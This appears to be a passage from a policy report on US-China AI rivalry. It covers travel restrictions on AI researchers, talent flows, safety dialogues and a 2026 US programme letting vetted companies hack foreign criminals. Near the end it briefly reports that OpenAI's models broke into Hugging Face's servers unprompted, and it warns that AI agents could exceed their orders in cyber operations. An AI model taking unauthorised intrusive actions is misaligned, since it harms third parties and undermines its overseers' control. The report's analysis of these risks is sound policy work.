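China mainly stops its own people from leaving, while the United States mainly keeps foreigners out. There are exceptions. For example, China's September rules also deny entry to foreigners on its countermeasures list (Mok 2026, *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*).

The dates don't fit simple retaliation either. China had reportedly stopped Manus's chief executive from leaving in March, and the travel approvals at Alibaba and DeepSeek became public 17 days before the American order of 12 June. The State Council issued its exit rules 40 days after that order, but they also cover tourist safety, visa fraud and immigration agents, so they were probably not a response to it. The American senators had introduced their bill more than a year earlier, and their letter was about espionage,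 not China's travel policy.

Even so, both governments restrict Chinese researchers' travel to the United States. Suppose 100 Chinese researchers want to attend a conference in San Francisco. If Beijing approves 60 and Washington grants visas to half of those, only 30 attend. The American hosts would not know which government had kept each of the other 70 away. American officials could truthfully say that Beijing had blocked 40 people, and Chinese officials could complain that Washington had refused 30 visas. Each side would see the other's limits as evidence of hostility, although neither had imposed its own in response to the other's.

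### Where researchers work

In October 2026 The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published two weeks earlier, gives the same ratio. For that study, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang examined more than 10,000 of the 25,677 researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. They counted anyone with an undergraduate degree from China as Chinese, whatever their passport.

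The ratio compares where people were working in 2025. It doesn't measure how many moved that year, and it misses most people who go home. Somebody who studied in Beijing, worked in California and then joined a Chinese lab would drop out of the 30 but would not be added to the other side of the ratio, which counts only people with American first degrees.

Other figures in the study show China keeping more of its researchers.

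| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading researchers with a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those researchers working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Leading researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Leading researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |

About half of China's gain would have happened even if its graduates had been as likely to leave as in 2022. If 57% of the larger 2025 group had stayed, as in 2022, those who stayed would have made up about 32% of the world's leading researchers, up from 26%. Because a higher proportion stayed, the actual share was about 39%. Ma and Yang attribute the higher rate of staying to China's booming AI industry and tighter American visa rules. The 2026 exit rules can't have caused it, because the data are from 2025.

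Most Chinese AI researchers already established in the United States have stayed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers at American institutions who had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the country, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. But the number of AI scholars moving to the United States from all countries has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to a finding cited in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*.

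Visa limits may do less to slow China than they once would have. Hsiao (2026), in *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline*, reports a Hoover Institution and Stanford study that found China now produces frontier AI researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad.

### Protecting secrets and losing people

There is a good security case for some of these limits. Technical controls do little to stop one employee from taking years of a lab's experience to a competitor. China's fear of losing whole teams is also reasonable after the Manus deal.

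Labs often most want to protect tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, an experienced engineer may be able to tell whether a training run that looks wrong will recover. Published papers and open model weights don't fully convey this knowledge. In CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a Singapore-based scholar named Li warns that "what stops moving is the tacit layer". Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. But China's travel approvals reportedly target founders and leading researchers, so the most experienced people may also travel less.

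Limits can also drive away researchers who have the knowledge the limits are supposed to protect. Suppose one of a lab's 200 foreign researchers would pass secrets to a rival state. Barring all 200 from the best models stops the spy, but if 20 others leave for jobs in that state, they take what they know with them. The ban helps only if the spy would have given away more than those 20 combined. That is possible, since a spy can copy files, but a lab could avoid most of the departures by restricting only the people who can reach the files.

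China faces a similar problem. Bloomberg's report suggests that engineers with global ambitions may go abroad earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to restrict. Ma told a Chinese-language newspaper that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent, as quoted in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). Chinese researchers in the United States may also hesitate to go home if they doubt they could leave again.

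### Losing sight of the other side's intentions

Travel also lets people find out what the other side is trying to do. An American who spends a week with Chinese researchers can get some idea of whether they talk mostly about customers or about superintelligence, and whether they worry about losing control of it. This knowledge is little help in building a model, but without it officials have to rely more on satellite pictures, official speeches and guesses.

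A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the loss could matter. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 40% chance that China is hiding a crash programme to build superintelligence. If the programme exists, each well-connected visitor has a 50% chance of noticing signs of it. After one visitor notices nothing, the official's estimate should fall to:

0.40 × 0.50 ÷ (0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60) = 25%

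The probability should fall from 40% to about 2% after five independent visitors notice nothing, but stay at 40% if nobody visits. The visits would be much less informative if Chinese officials chose whom every visitor met, because five people who see the same prepared display learn little more than one.

Travel limits can also create false signs of a secret programme. If a well-known researcher from DeepSeek stops appearing at foreign conferences, American analysts may wonder whether the researcher has joined a military project, when the real reason could be a refused travel request. Chinese analysts could make the same mistake about a Chinese-born engineer at an American lab who stops visiting China because of a security review. The limits would also reduce the contact that might correct these mistakes, so they could add to a spiral of mutual suspicion even if they succeeded in protecting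 secrets.

### Contacts that continue

Some contacts have continued. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, visited OpenAI's headquarters and briefed its staff on China's approach to AI safety. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the group also discussed coordinating internationally to slow the development of increasingly powerful AI. According to Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia's international work, American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks. Google DeepMind has also joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

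Americans also travel to China. In April, a delegation from an American institute spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing asking how Chinese counterparts approached AI risk. The delegation concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*.

Visits like these let each side ask about intentions without giving away model weights or training methods. They are limited because the visitors often don't build the models. Concordia's staff can explain the Chinese debate about safety, but they may not know what DeepSeek plans to train next, and the people who do know may now need permission to travel.

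Official talks haven't filled the gap. The two governments discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but those talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the talks' reliance on generalist diplomats and security officials, who had neither technical expertise in frontier models nor authority over them. The dialogue the two governments agreed to in September 2026 could have the same problem unless they include people who understand the models, among them some whose travel they now restrict.

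## Hacking back by AI companies

Hacking back looks more like an attack than any other kind of hardening, because the company enters somebody else's computers, often abroad, while locks, staff vetting and travel rules work on a lab's own premises or inside its own country. American law has long forbidden companies to hack back on their own. In August 2026 the US government ordered a programme under which selected companies may break into the computers of foreign criminal groups on its behalf.

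### Where American law draws the line

"Active cyber defence" covers measures with very different risks. At the mild end, a lab plants decoys on its own network, such as a worthless file that looks like model weights, and watches who opens them. A lab can also hide a tracking beacon in a real or fake file to learn where the file goes if it is stolen. At the extreme end, the lab hacks into the attacker's machines to erase what was stolen or disable the machines.

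The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one deliberately, even in response to an attack. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) explains that companies may generally do what they like on their own networks but run legal risks when they act outside them.

| Measure | Where it acts | Position under American law |
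|---|---|---|
| Decoys and monitoring | The company's own network | Generally legal |
| Tracking beacon | Starts on the company's network, may report from the thief's | Doubtful once it reports from outside |
| Seizing an attacker's web addresses | Internet companies' systems | Legal with a court order |
| Erasing files or disabling machines | The attacker's computers, or a third party's | A crime without government authority |

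Beacons are the hardest case. According to *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026), supporters argue that a thief who takes a file consents to whatever is in it. The paper also points out that many states and foreign countries, including China, have their own laws against hacking. A company that complied with American federal law could still be committing a crime where the server is located. International law is less strict. The legal scholar Couzigou finds that it gives companies no right to hack back but doesn't in principle prohibit it.

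Microsoft and Google, which both develop AI, have used court orders against cybercriminals. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an emergency order to disable the addresses of servers that controlled Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers. In 2026 Google used court orders to take down dozens of web domains belonging to IPIDEA, which routed traffic through other people's home devices. These cases are a poor guide to what a lab would do if a foreign state, rather than a criminal group, had its weights, because an American court order has little force over a server in Shanghai.

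### From the failed bill to the August memorandum

In October 2017 Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act*. It would have protected victims of persistent intrusions from prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, disrupt the continuing intrusion or learn how to prevent the next one. They would have had to notify the FBI first and wait for it to acknowledge the notice. The bill barred them from destroying other people's data but didn't expressly bar them from erasing their own, so a lab might have argued that it could delete its stolen weights.

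The bill directed defenders to take extreme care to avoid an "escalatory cycle of cyber activity", and its protection would have expired after two years. It died in committee, according to the bill tracker LegiScan, and a 2019 version did not become law either.

The idea returned under the second Trump administration. In December 2025 a draft strategy proposed enlisting companies against criminal and state-sponsored hackers, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025). The final version, the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), came out on 6 March. It promised to "unleash the private sector" by giving companies incentives to disrupt adversaries' networks, but did not authorise any company to hack. It also called intellectual property theft one of the greatest threats to the world's economies and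 promised to secure American AI models, but did not link either to private hacking.

On 12 August, President Trump signed the memorandum that created the programme. The memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), allows two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a system to collect information. In an effects operation, it manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems or the data on them. Erasing a stolen model from a foreign server would be an effects operation.

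Private American companies of any size may apply if they pass vetting of their skills, premises and staff. Each must sign a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, which may require a bond of at least $1 million that the company forfeits if it breaks the contract. The programme's two directors, one appointed by each department, must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anybody, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The memorandum does not make clear whether anyone more senior could approve such an operation.

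The text does not exclude AI labs. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expect most participants to be defence contractors and specialist hacking firms. But a lab could take part indirectly, because participating companies may make commercial agreements to receive threat information from other firms and propose operations in response. For example, a lab could tell a contractor where it thought its stolen weights were, and the contractor could ask for permission to go after them.

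The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures. On 15 October the administration was still staffing the programme's leadership, and how it would pay and protect companies was unresolved, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Whether the programme covers theft from AI labs

The programme may target only foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against Americans or American interests. It excludes any group that is "an institutional part of a foreign government" or operates wholly under a government's direction. The programme therefore could not target China's Ministry of State Security, the kind of thief that AI labs worry about most.

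The exclusion is narrower than it looks. The memorandum tells officials to assume that a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, and the word "wholly" means that the exclusion doesn't cover groups that work for a state only some of the time.

| Who stole from the lab | Whether the programme could target them |
|---|---|
| A foreign criminal gang | Yes |
| An intelligence service, clearly identified | No |
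| An intelligence service that has hidden its role | Yes, by mistake |
| Hackers who work for a state part of the time | Probably |
| A company accused of distillation | Only if distilling counts as a crime |

Suppose 100 foreign groups have stolen from American AI labs, and 40 of them are really state units. If clear intelligence exposes half of those units, the other 20 remain eligible targets, along with the 60 independent groups. A quarter of the programme's possible targets would then be units of foreign governments. Officials could still reject them, since the State Department and the intelligence agencies take part in the review. But Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption may show that the administration wants to target states' proxies.

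The last row of the table matters most for relations with China. The definition covers "any foreign group", so it might include the Chinese firms that American officials accuse of distillation. An operation against DeepSeek seems unlikely because the law on distillation is unsettled and the memorandum is mainly about fraud, but a Chinese lawyer could not rule one out from the text.

### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

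Even an intrusion meant only to learn about threats can alarm the other side, a problem the political scientist Ben Buchanan calls the cybersecurity dilemma. According to a Lawfare review of his 2017 book, Buchanan argues that a state has to get into a foreign network well in advance if it wants to be able to attack it. The best possible defence also requires getting into foreign networks, to see what attacks are coming. He concludes that states break in whenever they can, and treat intrusions into their own systems as threats.

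Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* describes a case from documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Chinese hackers were breaking into American networks, and defenders at the NSA asked the agency's own hackers to help them learn more about the group. The NSA hackers got into five computers the Chinese group worked from and found its new tools and lists of future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. American defenders could then prepare for attacks before they happened.

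The NSA's purpose was defensive, but a Chinese official who discovered the intrusion would have seen American spies inside Chinese computers, with access they could also use to cause damage. Buchanan compares this with stationing troops in a rival's territory to watch for an invasion. Troops would provoke a crisis at once, whereas states mostly tolerate spying. But hackers can move quickly from spying to sabotage, often using the same access.

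In Jervis's terms, observers can't distinguish offensive measures from defensive ones. The August memorandum makes the problem worse by defining surveillance to include collecting information for future effects operations. Given that White House definition, a foreign government that found an American contractor secretly copying files would have reason to expect an effects operation to follow.

### How a lab's response could escalate

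Suppose an American lab discovers that somebody has copied its weights and traces them to a server at a university in Singapore. The lab hacks into the server, deletes the weights and disables the machine.

First, the university may have had nothing to do with the theft. Attackers routinely work through other people's computers, including company servers, academic networks and personal devices. On a cloud service, disabling one rented machine may also affect customers who share the hardware. If the university was uninvolved, it would lose its research data while the thief moved to another server, and the government of Singapore, which is friendly to the United States, would ask why an American company had attacked a university there.

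If the server does belong to the thief, a Chinese firm that sometimes works for the security services, Beijing has to decide whether the lab acted on its own or for Washington. Under international law, a state is not automatically responsible for the actions of private groups it supports. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States was not responsible for the war crimes of the Nicaraguan contras, although it had financed and trained them and helped choose their targets, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyberspace's Other Attribution Problem*. A lab that hacked back without telling anyone would probably be acting privately by that standard, but Chinese officials might not apply it to a company whose models run on the Pentagon's classified networks.

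Under the August programme, participating companies act only on the government's behalf and officials approve each operation, which leaves little doubt about the government's involvement. Eichensehr warned in *Would the United States Be Responsible for Private Hacking?* that even the FBI's voluntary review of plans in the 2017 bill might make the United States responsible for what companies did. The new programme involves far more government control than that review.

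Doubt about who is responsible for an intrusion can also prevent escalation. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews of Buchanan's book, Nina Kollars suggests that a state may hold back from a violent response because it can't be sure another state was behind the intrusion. Federal control removes some of that doubt.

The victim could also retaliate against the company. When the FBI and its partners disrupted a hacking campaign known as Flax Typhoon, hackers based in China tried to overwhelm them with junk traffic, but gave up once they realised they were attacking the FBI. Raghavan and colleagues point out that a private company would not have that protection. A lab with overseas offices would be especially exposed, and its model weights would be an obvious target. The law firm Steptoe adds in *Private Sector Hackers* that operations against criminals could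 lead states that work with those criminals to step up their own campaigns.

### When the company has a model that finds flaws

A company with a model like Anthropic's Mythos could hack back far more often than an ordinary victim. It could search the attackers' software for weaknesses and have AI agents exploit them within minutes. Anti-hacking law makes no exception for this. In an example from Raghavan and colleagues, a company could legally use Mythos to find a flaw in ransomware and clean its own computers, but would break the law by using that flaw against the criminals' servers.

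The first danger is that more operations mean more mistakes. If a company identifies the right machine 95% of the time and carries out ten operations a year, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one error. If AI lets it carry out 1,000 a year, it should expect 50 errors, any of which might hit a hospital or a foreign ministry.

Human approval would limit this, but officials might not keep up with the proposals. If AI agents prepared 500 proposals a day and each took an official two hours to check, the programme would need 125 officials checking proposals full-time. Officials would be tempted to approve operations in batches or let another AI system check them, and the memorandum already requires the programme to automate its work where appropriate.

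Agents can also exceed their instructions. *Just Security* points out that the memorandum doesn't exclude operations run by AI. That summer, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers although nobody had told them to attack anyone. Agents ordered to attack a real target could do more harm if they exceeded their orders, and the target might be able to respond with military force. *Just Security* proposes safeguards such as testing the agents on simulated networks, building in a way to shut them down, and allowing them fewer targets than human hackers.

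A company that strikes back also has a reason to keep some software flaws secret, because once it reports a flaw, the software's maker can repair it and the company can no longer use it against thieves. Keeping the flaw secret leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. This would undermine labs' best argument for owning such models, which is that the models help people repair software.

Tools that a lab built for hacking back would be another target for thieves, and they might leak. In June 2017 Defense One described a global ransomware attack thought to have used tools stolen from the NSA, the second such attack in two months.

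Even if a lab erased only one file, it would show rivals that it was willing to send its model into foreign computers, and that would matter more to them than the size of the response. Chinese officials already worry about the NSA's reported use of Mythos, and they would then have to worry about the company too.

### The arguments over private hacking

Supporters argue that the government is too slow and has too few skilled people to deal with most attacks. The 2017 bill noted that the Justice Department had prosecuted only 153 cases of computer fraud in 2015. Companies see attacks on their own systems first, and the August memorandum says they have the scale, speed and capacity to give the United States an advantage. Hacking back would also make attacks riskier, as other forms of punishment do, because attackers could lose their tools and servers.

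The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* criticizes Congress for failing in forty years to settle whether victims may interrupt a theft in progress. The criticism is fair, but the case for hacking back is weaker for AI labs than for many other victims. A lab that limits its outgoing data should have time to notice a transfer of its weights, and it can stop the transfer by cutting its own connection, without touching the thief's computer. Hacking back becomes useful only after the weights have gone, when the thief may already have made another copy, and erasing one copy achieves nothing if another remains.

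The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks private hacking is an "incredibly dumb idea". In *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?*, Schneier (2026) argues that counterattacks are part of war but amount to revenge in peacetime. They punish people who have had no trial, and attackers are hard to identify on the internet because the computer that seems responsible may belong to another victim. Schneier compares the policy to letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. A bill from Representative David Schweikert would let the president issue such letters against people involved in cybercrime, and its wording extends to foreign governments.

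Schneier wrote in April, before the memorandum. Federal control answers part of his criticism, because a company in the programme can't decide for itself whom to punish. Cooper and Chertoff describe the arrangement as closer to ordinary defence contracting than to the unrestricted hacking back of earlier proposals. But the courts have not tested the arrangement. The anti-hacking law exempts the authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but no court has directly decided whether the exemption covers contractors.

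Government control does less to address mistaken identity, because officials can be misled too, and a person whose computer they wrongly approve for destruction still gets no trial. It also removes much of the speed that supporters want. An operation that needs a written plan, two directors and consultation with half a dozen agencies will rarely catch a thief in the act. If the government shortens the process to keep up with attackers, it will have less control, and the programme will be closer to what Schneier opposes.

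### Whether cyber operations escalate in practice

States have been hacking each other for two decades without the wars that some people predicted. In the introduction to *Roundtable 10-6*, Joseph Nye cites a database of almost 200 state-sponsored attacks by 16 countries, in which attacks rose from one in 2005 to more than 20 in 2017. Kollars observes that great powers had not fought the cyber wars that theory led people to expect.

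Another reviewer, Jon Lindsay, explains this, in Nye's summary, by saying that leaders avoid cyber operations early in a crisis because they seem too provocative, and later because military force seems more effective. In between, hacking gives states a way to compete without fighting, and both sides have a tacit interest in keeping it below the level of war. On this view, knowing about the cybersecurity dilemma may help states escape it. Rebecca Slayton, also in the roundtable, disputes the common belief that attackers always have the advantage. She thinks the advantage depends on the particular adversaries.

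This record is fairly strong evidence that a single intrusion, even one that the victim discovers, is unlikely to start a war, but it is weaker evidence about a large programme of intrusions. If none of 200 independent operations led to armed conflict, a standard statistical rule implies that the risk per operation could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, 100 operations would carry a 78% chance of at least one conflict. The real risk is probably much lower, but 200 operations without a conflict are too few to show that thousands more would be safe.

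The actors in these cases were also mostly governments, which could choose when to stop. Lindsay's explanation assumes that leaders weigh each operation against the wider relationship with the rival. A company that has just lost its most valuable model cares mainly about getting it back, and an AI agent may not consider the relationship at all. Requiring federal approval would restore some of that restraint but would also make the operation an act of the United States.

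A lab that hacks back could also escalate the AI competition without starting an armed conflict. China could respond to the intrusion by hacking more labs, moving its research onto secret networks or giving its military a larger role.
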